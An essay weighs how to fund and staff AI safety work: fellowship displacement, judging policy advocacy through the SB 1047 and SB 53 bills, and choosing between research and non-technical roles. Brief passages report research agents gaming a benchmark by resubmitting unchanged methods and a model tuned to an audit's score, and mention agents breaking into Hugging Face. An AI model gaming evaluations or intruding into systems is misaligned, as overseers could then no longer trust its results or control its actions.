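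Suppose the field has 100 senior researchers who can each supervise four juniors, and 380 of those 400 places are full. A fellowship then produces 50 new researchers, all of whom would otherwise have worked in another field. The first 20 fill the empty places and add to the research done. The other 30 can get a place only if somebody else misses out. Employers may gain a little by choosing from a better group, but these 30 hardly change the amount of research done. If the fellowship cost $5 million, that is $100,000 for each new researcher but $250,000 for each empty place it filled.

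Five more senior researchers would create another 20 places, so most of the remaining 30 people could start work. A programme that recruited experienced researchers from universities or industry could therefore spend several times as much on each person and still achieve more per dollar. This comparison would change again once those places were full.

AI tools may make the shortage of mentors worse. Interviewees told MATS that experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the code is badly designed, while juniors tend to accept it. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. If they are right, a fellowship that trains people to run experiments for someone else's research agenda may be preparing them for jobs that will soon be scarcer.

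Some junior entrants clearly add to the total work done. A graduate who can work alone doesn't need one of the supervised places, and one who starts an organisation may create jobs for others. If 10 percent of MATS's alumni really found lasting organisations, those founders could account for much of the programme's value. An applicant who loses a job to a fellow may also do something useful elsewhere.

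How a fellowship helps people also affects how much displacement it causes. An unsigned analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey, which had 123 respondents, counted the benefits alumni reported: research or technical skill (32 mentions), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Better skills make someone more productive in any job, whereas a stronger CV may only move them ahead of an equally good applicant. A trusted reference can also persuade an employer to fill a post it would otherwise have left empty. According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to answer the survey.

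Fellowships also use mentors' time. A recent MATS cohort placed about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, some of whom could presumably have supervised staff instead. The mentors get help with their research in return, but a cost per entrant calculated from the programme's budget doesn't include their hours.

Displacement is probably less of a problem for people trained in operations or field-building, where employers struggle to fill posts. A programme that turned an organised graduate into a competent programme manager might therefore add nearly a full person to the field. But a graduate who still lacked what employers wanted would become another rejected applicant.

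## How can anyone tell whether policy work made a difference?

A training programme can at least compare the people it admitted with those it narrowly rejected, but a group that campaigns for an AI law can't observe how the legislature would have voted without the campaign. Donors still have to judge the group's work, often years before anyone knows whether the law made AI safer.

### Why one victory is weak evidence

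Suppose a bill has a 50 percent chance of passing without a campaign and a 53 percent chance with an effective one. If the bill passes, that is only slight evidence that the campaign worked, because passage is just 1.06 times as likely with an effective campaign as without one. Someone who was 50 percent confident that the campaign worked should now be about 51.5 percent confident. If the bill fails, their confidence should fall to about 48.5 percent.

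The campaign may still have been an excellent use of money. If the law is worth $200 million to society, raising its chance of passing by three percentage points is worth $6 million. But to detect an effect this small from results alone, an evaluator would need about 2,200 similar bills, and would have to know that half would have passed anyway. A campaign that raised a bill's chances from 5 to 50 percent would be much easier to recognise, because the bill would be ten times as likely to pass if the campaign worked as if it didn't.

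AI safety has had only a handful of important bills, and many groups worked on each, so it is hard to tell what any one group contributed. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compare two American campaigns with the same problem. Advocates of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars over decades on research, coalitions and local organising, and won in 2010. Supporters of cap and trade, a system of tradable limits on carbon emissions, campaigned on a similar scale for more than a decade, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. Every organisation in the winning coalition could still tell its donors that it had been decisive. Shapley values would divide the credit so that the shares add up to the whole, but calculating them requires estimating what each smaller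 coalition would have achieved.

Some of the best evidence also stays private. For example, the Center for AI Policy would not name the congressional offices that had accepted its edits. Past success is a poor guide to what will work next, because opponents learn. According to Teles and Schmitt, flooding Congress with phone calls was once an effective way to show mass support but became nearly useless once everyone did it.

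Proving that a group got a law passed would not show that the law reduced the risk from AI. A duty to write safety plans might change how companies build their models, or it might just produce documents. If no catastrophe follows, that may be because none would have happened even without the law.

### What research on lobbying has found

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) dealt with the shortage of comparable cases by studying 98 issues on which groups were lobbying the US federal government between 1999 and 2002. To avoid studying only well-known disputes, the researchers chose organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, with more active ones more likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation which issue he or she had worked on most recently, then followed that issue for about four years.

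By the end of the study, policy had not changed at all on about six in ten issues. Richer sides did little better than poorer ones. On the 64 issues where the researchers compared lobbying budgets, the side that spent more got what it wanted 52 percent of the time. The side that gave more to election campaigns got what it wanted 47 percent of the time.

Money may still matter. Groups spend more when they expect a hard fight, and a strong push by one side tends to provoke a response from the other, so their efforts may cancel out. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. The side seeking change was much richer on 12 of them, and policy changed on five of those. The defenders of existing policy were much richer on the other seven, and policy changed on one.

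Sides seeking change had a 17 percent chance of success within two years if they were at the 20th percentile in relative resources, compared with 32 percent at the 80th. After four years, resources and success were not significantly linked. If the extra resources caused the two-year difference and five equal groups had supplied all of them, each group would have added about three percentage points, as in the imaginary campaign above.

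Support from government officials seemed to matter more. Committee chairs and agency officials were the allies most consistently associated with success, though the association was weak. Defenders of existing policy had an estimated 29 percent chance of preserving it for two years when the president's administration wanted change, compared with 88 percent when the administration did not.

The broad pattern, though perhaps not the exact figures, probably applies to AI policy, where two rival election networks have each raised tens of millions of dollars. Baumgartner and colleagues mostly studied long-running disputes. Politicians' views on AI are less settled, so early spending might have more effect. Their study also came before a 2010 Supreme Court decision that let independent groups spend without limit on elections. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains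 an influence paradox* (2014), the positions of a few entrenched groups can matter even when total spending cancels out. In AI, those groups are likely to include the largest companies.

Experiments are better at separating cause from coincidence, but they have tested smaller steps towards influence. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, reports an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In 2013 the group emailed 191 House offices to request meetings with local CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns. The email called them "active political donors" in a randomly chosen third of the offices and "concerned constituents" in the rest. A member of Congress or chief of staff agreed to attend in eight of the 64 offices told about the donations (12.5 percent) and three of the other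 127 (2.4 percent).

Being known as donors therefore helped people meet someone senior, although the two groups of offices were about equally likely to offer some kind of meeting. Only nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, which is too few to tell whether being known as donors won it any support. The offices also all belonged to one party. Still, an AI policy group backed by well-known donors may get more senior meetings than an equally expert group without them, so a funder shouldn't treat a list of such meetings as proof that the group changes minds.

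In *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer tested whether information from lobbyists changes what legislators publicly support. In four experiments in two state legislatures, lobbyists gave policy research to randomly chosen legislators, and none of the experiments found a detectable effect. In the first, on bills to help veterans, legislators co-sponsored 16.3 percent of the bills in the control condition, 13.5 percent when an advocate was assigned to brief them, and 26.7 percent when a legislative staff member was assigned to give the same briefing. Adjusting for chance differences between the bills reduced the staff member's effect to about 4 percentage points.

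The other three experiments relied mostly on emails and measured whether legislators posted their support on Twitter. Hardly any did, so these experiments are a weak test of what a good lobbyist can do. All the proposals were also well advanced, and an advocate may have the most influence while somebody is still deciding what to put in a bill. For AI policy, the first experiment gives some reason to value people who work inside a legislature more than those who visit it, but it involved only one staff member and a familiar subject.

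### Judging the advocate

Teles and Schmitt conclude that funders should judge advocates mostly by their work over many years, and less by any single campaign. They think a good organisation notices political changes early, drops tactics that stop working and has the trust of policymakers and other groups. Funders can find this out by following the politics closely, reading the organisation's work and asking people who deal with it, while allowing for rivals being too harsh and friends too kind. Since nobody knows in advance which strategy will suit the moment, Teles and Schmitt also recommend funding many different efforts and assessing the results together.

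Their advice suits AI policy in one respect, because the politics of AI change too fast for a fixed plan to be much use. But they support it with examples and don't test whether funders who follow it choose better groups. In a field as small as AI safety, asking around may mainly reveal who is well connected. Few AI policy groups have a long record to judge, and a funder who expects dangerous AI within five years can't wait decades for them to build one.

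Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* describes nine conditions that funders can assess alongside expert judgement, including whether a proposal has effective champions and good timing. A funder that wrote down its assessments before each campaign could at least check later whether they predicted the outcomes.

### Following the evidence in a single case

Evaluators who can't compare many campaigns can still examine one closely. One method is contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed. It starts with a specific question, such as whether a group helped get a rule on reporting accidents into an AI law. The evaluator lists the steps by which the group's work was supposed to lead to the rule. For example, the group's researchers publish a proposal, a senator's staff read it, the senator puts it in a bill, and the governor signs the bill. For each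 step, the evaluator also notes what else could have caused it.

They then gather the available evidence and write a first account of what the group contributed. They ask people who might disagree to find fault with it, then look for more evidence on the weakest steps and revise the account. They usually judge that the group was, or was not, one of several causes. Contribution analysis doesn't give the group a percentage of the credit.

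In process tracing, an evaluator lists rival explanations for an outcome and asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if each explanation were true. Suppose a group says it wrote a rule that ended up in a bill and sent it to the senator responsible. If the group first contacted the senator's office a week after the rule appeared in the bill, the claim is almost certainly false. Earlier contact would only show that the claim is possible, since dozens of other groups may have called too.

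An email that gave the office the exact wording before anyone else had used it would be much stronger evidence. Suppose an evaluator had a 40 percent chance of finding such an email if the claim were true and a 2 percent chance if it were false. Finding one would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by 20. Not finding one would be only weak evidence against the claim, because many conversations leave no record.

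A ratio of 20 to 1 is far better than the 1.06 to 1 that comes from knowing only that the bill passed. The email would show who wrote the rule, but the evaluator would still have to ask whether somebody else would have suggested something similar.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California has tried twice to regulate the most advanced AI models. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later.

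In California, outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill, and often help to draft it. SB 1047 had three such sponsors, which responded jointly to its veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The list of campaign groups for SB 53 comes from Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025). The duties are as reported by the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) and by StateScoop.

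| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main campaign groups | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Economic Security California Action, Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Safe AI Project |
| Main duties of developers | Give safety plans to the attorney general, be able to shut models down, face liability for harm | Publish safety frameworks, report major incidents, protect whistleblowers |
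| Positions of large AI companies | OpenAI opposed it | OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it, and Anthropic backed it |
| Result | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 |

*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported that OpenAI was one of many opponents of SB 1047 in Silicon Valley. Representative Nancy Pelosi also criticised the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. The legislature was not the main obstacle, as the Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Newsom then vetoed it. To explain why the second bill became law, an evaluator therefore has to explain why Newsom signed it.

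In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give people a "false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that it makes little sense to let companies develop dangerous systems and then regulate their uses, because nobody could enforce the rules. Newsom's objection can't fully explain why he treated the two bills differently, because SB 53 is also aimed at the largest companies.

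Newsom's own advisers probably had more to do with it. He announced an expert panel at the same time as the veto, according to the website California Compute. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes SB 53 as enacting the recommendations of the group Newsom had convened. The office published this while waiting for Newsom's decision, so it had good reason to emphasise Newsom's role. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*, a news report reposted by meetrajeshwar (2025), gives a similar account and adds that Wiener worked with the governor's office and appealed directly to the big AI companies. An evaluator could check the panel's influence by comparing the texts. A recommendation that was missing from SB 1047 but appeared in the panel's report and then in SB 53 would be strong evidence of it.

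The companies' positions also changed along with the bill. SB 53 relies on disclosure and doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down, and Meta called it "a positive step" after the signing. KQED made the connection in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Newsom plausibly found the bill easier to sign because the industry no longer fought it. But he may also have wanted the state to act because federal regulation was uncertain, and the two bills differ in too many ways to say how much each reason mattered.

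Economic Security California Action says that it, Wiener, Encode and the Safe AI Project led a multi-year campaign that ended with SB 53. The claim fits what is publicly known, since the group and Encode worked on both bills. KQED reports that Encode was also one of the main organisers of a letter to Newsom from more than 20 technology and youth safety groups. The letter is decent evidence that Encode built a coalition, but it doesn't show that Newsom would have vetoed the bill without it. Anthropic's public endorsement came late in the legislative session, so it might have reassured the governor but cannot have shaped the earlier drafts.

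The advocates have a better claim to an indirect effect, through a bill that was vetoed. In his veto message, Newsom acknowledged that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. He announced his panel the same day, and would have had less reason to do so without a bill to reject. The panel's work then influenced SB 53. If this account is right, the campaign for SB 1047 was an important cause of the later law, and anyone who assessed the campaign in October 2024 would have underrated it.

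The public list of credits would also mislead a donor. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund helped lead the 2024 campaign but is missing from the list of leaders in the 2025 press release. Its work on the first bill may have mattered as much as anything the other groups did on the second. To learn more, an evaluator would need dated drafts of both bills and candid interviews with Newsom's staff and the companies that opposed SB 1047.

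None of this shows how much SB 53 reduces risk. Some large AI companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law's main benefit may be to keep them from stopping. It could do more if incident reports revealed a danger that companies would have hidden, or if other states copied it. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, thought other states might do so, but warned that Congress might override state rules of this kind. An estimate of the campaign's value should therefore include the chance that the law won't last.

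### How funders decide anyway

Funders often rely on their opinion of the people doing the work. Austin Chen of Manifund, replying to Trazzi, compared AI safety grants to investments in very young companies, where funders have to bet on unproven teams, and said that impressions travel by word of mouth in such a close-knit field. Judging the people is close to what Teles and Schmitt recommend, but the AI safety field has had less time to find out whose judgement is good. A funder could improve on word of mouth by speaking both to a group's allies and to legislative staff who rejected its proposals.

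Funders can also look at intermediate outcomes, which should come before a change in policy. Examples include placing someone in a government office, getting a legislator to adopt a paragraph of text or gaining a new sponsor for a bill. These outcomes are useful only if they tend to lead to policy changes. On the evidence above, a meeting with a senior official is a fairly weak sign of influence. A placement in a legislator's office may be more promising, because the staff member in the veterans experiment was more persuasive than the advocate. But legislators may have trusted the staff member because he or she did not seem like a lobbyist. If legislators came to see former fellows as agents of a movement or an AI company, that advantage could disappear.

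Adopted text is easy to verify but also easy to overvalue. A group whose funder counts adopted clauses has a reason to propose minor ones that nobody will oppose. Teles and Schmitt add that a small early win can make later change harder, because it can alert opponents, exhaust campaigners and let politicians feel they have dealt with the problem.

Some funders, including Longview, also make rough cost-effectiveness estimates. Estimates for policy work should include possible harm as well as benefit, as in this invented example of a $1 million campaign.

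| Possible effect | Change in probability | Value if it happens | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful law passes | +3 points | +$200m | +$6m |
| A weak law delays a better one | +2 points | −$100m | −$2m |
| One party turns against AI safety | +1 point | −$300m | −$3m |

The three effects add up to $1 million, so the campaign just covers its cost. If it had no effect on the chance of a party turning against AI safety, it would be worth $3 million more than it cost. If it raised that chance by two points, it would do $2 million more harm than good, on top of the $1 million it cost. Nobody can measure a one-point difference in that chance, so a careful funder may be unable to tell whether the campaign is worth funding.

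The harms in the table are realistic, although nobody has measured them for AI. Newsom's worry about a false sense of security applies to any law that looks stronger than it is, including the one he signed. Campaigns may also make legislators trust safety groups less. The advertisements that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran against Representative Lori Trahan didn't discuss her draft law's safety provisions, according to Leicht, and one ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

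Polarisation may do less to block laws than advocates fear. Baumgartner and colleagues found that policy was just as likely to change on partisan issues as on others. But a partisan victory may be harder to keep. In one of their cases, a new president partly reversed his predecessor's policy on building roads in national forests. An AI safety law that only one party supports could face the same risk after an election.

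The advice to make many bets and tolerate failures is also limited by the harm a failure can do. A failed advertising campaign can damage the reputation of every other safety group, including those that opposed it. A funder can therefore take many chances on research and quiet drafting, but should ask other groups how an attack on a politician could harm them before paying for one.

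## Is a non-technical role worth more than technical research at the margin?

Someone with offers from both a lobbying group and a research laboratory can't wait years to find out whether the lobbying works. Several people in AI safety have published general advice relevant to this choice, and most of it favours non-technical work, but their reasons partly conflict.

### The case for non-technical work

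Chris Clay, who also collected the figures on fellowship alumni, thinks the field trains too many researchers and too few people for other roles. For *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* (Clay, 2025), he spent about 30 hours on research and talked to people around the field, including leaders of AI safety organisations. They largely agreed that recruiting for non-research roles mattered more, but they disagreed about which roles. A few still wanted more exceptional researchers. Clay admits there is very little data on what the field needs.

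He also thinks the imbalance wastes ability. Research fellowships accept fewer than 5 percent of applicants, and many people who now run organisations or work on policy entered the field as researchers, so they may be using their second-best skill. Someone who narrowly misses a fellowship, at the 94th percentile in research, might be at the 99th percentile in advocacy. If the two abilities were unrelated, one in a hundred rejected applicants would be that good at advocacy. Fellowships turn away thousands of people a year, so that would be enough to staff several groups the size of the Center for AI Policy.

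Besides research managers, 80,000 Hours' January 2026 list of overlooked roles includes executives, founders, field-builders, communicators and support staff. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone who has managed and grown a team of more than 30 people could make a big difference at a leading safety organisation, even without much direct experience of AI. The list is about technical AI safety, so many of these jobs exist to help researchers do more.

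Grantmaking can have a similar effect. A commenter on *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* thought one grantmaker had achieved far more than he would have as a researcher. He had funded dozens of projects, many by people who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety.

In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* (Dickens, 2025), a report commissioned by the think tank Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens recommends talking to policymakers about the risk of extinction and drafting laws to reduce it. He prefers this to technical research mainly because he thinks it gets much less money. He also thinks researchers are nowhere near solving misalignment. By contrast, regulation is popular with the public, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it.

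Dickens acknowledges that he spent three months on the report, has no background in policy, and did not seriously try to estimate how much work goes into research compared with policy. In *Where I am donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025), he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. He called this the "least-bad plan" and admitted he had no strong argument for ranking it above the others.

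*Stop donating to AI safety research* also argues for advocacy on the grounds that companies can ignore a safety method until a law requires it. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* goes further, arguing that research could make a catastrophe more likely. If only careful companies adopt new safety methods, and those methods slow them down, careless companies will pull ahead. This is a good argument about expensive methods, but a careless company might adopt a cheap one that made its product more reliable. Research that lowers the cost of safety can therefore help even without a law.

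Dickens and 80,000 Hours both recommend non-technical jobs, but their reasons are hard to reconcile. Managing, recruiting and funding technical researchers gets its value from the research, so these jobs are nearly worthless if the research has almost no chance of working in time. Anyone ranking "non-technical work" against research therefore has to say which non-technical work they mean.

### The case for research

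Dickens would like a rule that makes companies stop training larger systems when a certain warning sign appears, and not resume until they have put certain safeguards in place. Somebody first has to do the research to find out which sign to look for and which safeguards work. Dickens says nobody knows how to write regulations that would prevent extinction, and takes this as a reason to halt development. It is also a reason to do more research, because unless the halt is permanent, somebody has to use the time to make AI safe.

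Outstanding researchers are also hard to replace. In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, the forum user tlevin (2022) urged more people to try technical research early in their careers. In May 2023 tlevin withdrew this advice because policy had come to seem more tractable and alignment research less so, but still made an exception for people with outstanding talent for alignment research.

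Technical knowledge may be harder than management skill to acquire later in a career. Clay imagined two applicants for a senior management post, one who had gone through MATS and risen to research manager, and one with an MBA who had managed people at a technology company. Clay thought many employers would see the researcher as more committed to AI safety. A commenter with long experience of hiring would choose the researcher for a different reason. They thought a researcher can learn to manage people adequately, but the manager might never understand the research well enough to set priorities. A mathematician who had worked as a civil servant agreed, and said that all the non-technical people they had taught maths to at an effective altruist organisation dropped out.

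Both commenters were discussing who should become a manager, so their argument supports technical training more than a career in research. It also hardly applies to accountants or lobbyists.

Research results are easier to check than political influence because experiments, unlike votes, can be rerun. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research is nevertheless hard to check. Anyone can see whether a model scored higher on an honesty test, but it takes judgement to decide whether a much more capable model would stay honest when it could do serious harm, and experts may all make the same mistake. Later experiments eventually reveal such errors in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover them only after a company had released a dangerous system.

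### Neglected and hard to fill

Choosing between a non-technical role and technical research requires comparing how important the work is as well as how neglected it is. In his report, Dickens estimates that work on making advanced AI good for animals gets less than 5 percent of the resources that go to AI safety, and he recommends it partly for that reason. But he gave his own money to a campaign against extinction risk, because he expected such work to do more good at equal funding and thought that the campaigns he liked best might be even more neglected.

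A post that is hard to fill isn't necessarily important either. Suppose a think tank has an 80 percent chance of finding nobody to run its events, and a good events manager would add the equivalent of 0.5 researcher-years a year. If any other hire would be just as good, a suitable applicant can expect to add 0.4 researcher-years a year (80 percent of 0.5). The think tank could fill its research post within a week, but the best applicant would add 0.6 more than the runner-up, which is more than the events manager would add. The third-best applicant for the research post adds nothing by applying, though, and might do better to run the events.

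Averages can also mislead about the value of one more hire. 80,000 Hours thinks each of BlueDot Impact's seven staff has probably done more for AI safety than they would have in a job without a multiplier effect. Its illustrative figure of nearly 100 extra careers comes to about 14 per employee. An eighth employee might add fewer, because BlueDot has already written its courses and many of the people most likely to benefit have already taken them. They could also add more, for instance by running a new course that nobody else had time for.

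### When AI does part of the research

AI systems can now do some alignment research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten known problems, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Two of the three authors have ties to Anthropic.

For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small AI model to behave better, and spent about 30 minutes training it. A separate program scored the result on public tests, and the agents shared what they had learned before trying again. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems.

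The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a person cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $128, plus the computer chips used for training, while a single human proposal could cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

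The comparison put the human researchers at a disadvantage because they could not test or revise their ideas. The winning automated method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised its score. The agents cheated in 2.4 percent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a better score. Chen and colleagues excluded those attempts.

They also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten problems, close to the released model's 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 had been working to improve its score on that audit, so the score is weak evidence about problems the audit doesn't cover.

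If these findings hold up, someone who tries out new training methods against an existing test now adds less than they would have in 2025. Most technical organisations that MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 still mainly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established line of research, but most expected people who could start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. Demand was also growing for people who manage projects or turn findings into policy. 80,000 Hours likewise expects a greater need for experienced managers who can check AI's work and coordinate teams of people and AI systems.

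Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to think that an excellent researcher could instead become more valuable. Chen and colleagues chose problems that researchers could already measure, and people had selected the tests. Somebody still has to decide which tests matter, and whether 20 studies that share an assumption should count as 20 pieces of evidence. AI-written research may be especially hard to judge, because training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. An excellent researcher could have many more experiments to direct and more subtle errors to catch, and a manager without technical knowledge could do little of this.

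AI can also do some non-technical work, such as comparing two versions of a bill, drafting a memo, sorting job applications or tracking a budget. There seems to be no study like Chen's of policy or operations work in AI safety, so it is unclear whether AI will reduce the need for junior analysts and administrators faster than the need for junior researchers.

Work that depends on relationships is probably safer from automation. MATS Research's interviewees said that people learn much of what they need to know about government only by working in it, and 80,000 Hours thinks the social and entrepreneurial skills of field-builders are hard to automate. Demand for operations staff won't necessarily grow with the amount of research, though, because automated researchers need computing power and someone to check their results, but not office space, payroll or visas.

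### When time is short

If very powerful AI is only a few years away, work that produces results sooner is more valuable. Dickens uses this to argue for advocacy over research, but it also counts against some non-technical work. A university group that recruits first-year students may take longer to have an effect than an experiment that finishes next month.

Shorter timelines can also increase the need for grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff at Coefficient Giving write that they increasingly look for people to fill particular gaps because they haven't received good applications to fill them. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging proposals. The staff were also using the post to recruit grantmakers, so they had a reason to stress the shortage.

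Policy staff may have become more valuable since July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Governments and laboratories have since become more open to slowing AI development, so a group that already has a draft law and government contacts might now achieve more in a few months than it had in several years. Companies also have a stronger commercial reason to pay for research that prevents similar incidents, so a donor-funded researcher doing the same work may add less than before.

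Timing matters a lot for someone thinking of changing careers. Suppose a policy adviser's year is normally worth as much as a researcher's, but three times as much during a 12-month window that opens now. Over five years, an adviser who starts today contributes 7 researcher-years, while a researcher contributes 5. A researcher who spends two years retraining as an adviser misses the window and contributes only 3. A researcher who can already explain the research to officials could take a year's leave to do so and then return, contributing 7 in total.

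But the new openness might also make researchers more valuable. A government considering a pause will want to know how to tell whether companies are obeying it and when they can safely resume, and both questions are partly technical. The openness may fade, or provoke industry groups into lobbying harder.

Advocacy groups may also fail to create enough jobs in time for experienced lobbyists to use a political opportunity. A British lobbyist with five or six years' experience and good government contacts commented on *Stop donating to AI safety research* that they had seen only one or two suitable roles in the previous six to twelve months.

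### Two candidates

Personal fit is how well someone would do a particular job compared with the other people who might do it. Suppose an institute is hiring a researcher and a research manager, and the manager would oversee six average researchers.

Maya has just finished a PhD in machine learning. She is very good at choosing research problems, but she dislikes meetings and avoids difficult conversations. Daniel led a large engineering team for ten years. He can follow a research paper but has few original ideas, and his colleagues tend to finish projects that would otherwise stall. As the manager of six researchers, Daniel would make them 20 percent more productive, which adds 1.2 researcher-years a year. Maya would make them 5 percent more productive, and the runner-up for the job would make them 10 percent more productive.

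| Researcher-years added per year | Research post | Manager post |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Daniel | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Runner-up for that post | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Maya's gain over the runner-up | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Daniel's gain over the runner-up | −0.1 | 0.6 |

Maya should take the research post and Daniel the manager post. A general rule that either kind of work is more valuable would lead one of them to choose the wrong post.

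However, people can sometimes add more in the job they are worse at. Suppose Daniel goes elsewhere, nobody else applies to be manager, and the runner-up for the research post turns out to be nearly as good as Maya, at 1.6. Maya would now add only 0.2 researcher-years as a researcher, but 0.3 as manager. The institute would gain slightly more if she managed, even though she is still a much better researcher than manager. It might gain more still by continuing to look for a manager like Daniel.

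### What to find out about a vacancy

Besides asking who would otherwise get the job, a candidate can learn several things that matter more than whether an employer calls it technical.

| What to find out | How it could change the decision |
|---|---|
| What is holding the team back now | A second manager adds little to a team that lacks good researchers |
| How good the work it supports is | Making a poor project run twice as fast achieves little |
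| Who will use the results | A policy memo may matter only if an official has asked for it |
| When the new hire could start being useful | A long training period could outlast a political opportunity |
| Which tasks AI is likely to take over soon | The job could become mostly checking AI's work, or disappear |
| How long the funding will last | A great job may end before the work pays off |
| What damage a mistake could do | A careless advocate can harm other groups |

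For a candidate who is still unsure, later career options also matter. 80,000 Hours says that it is generally easier to move from research or policy into field-building than the other way round, and that field-building is less impressive to employers outside AI safety. That is a reason for a promising researcher who has a research offer to try research first. Someone who has spent a year failing to get a research job gives up much less by taking a good job running a fellowship.
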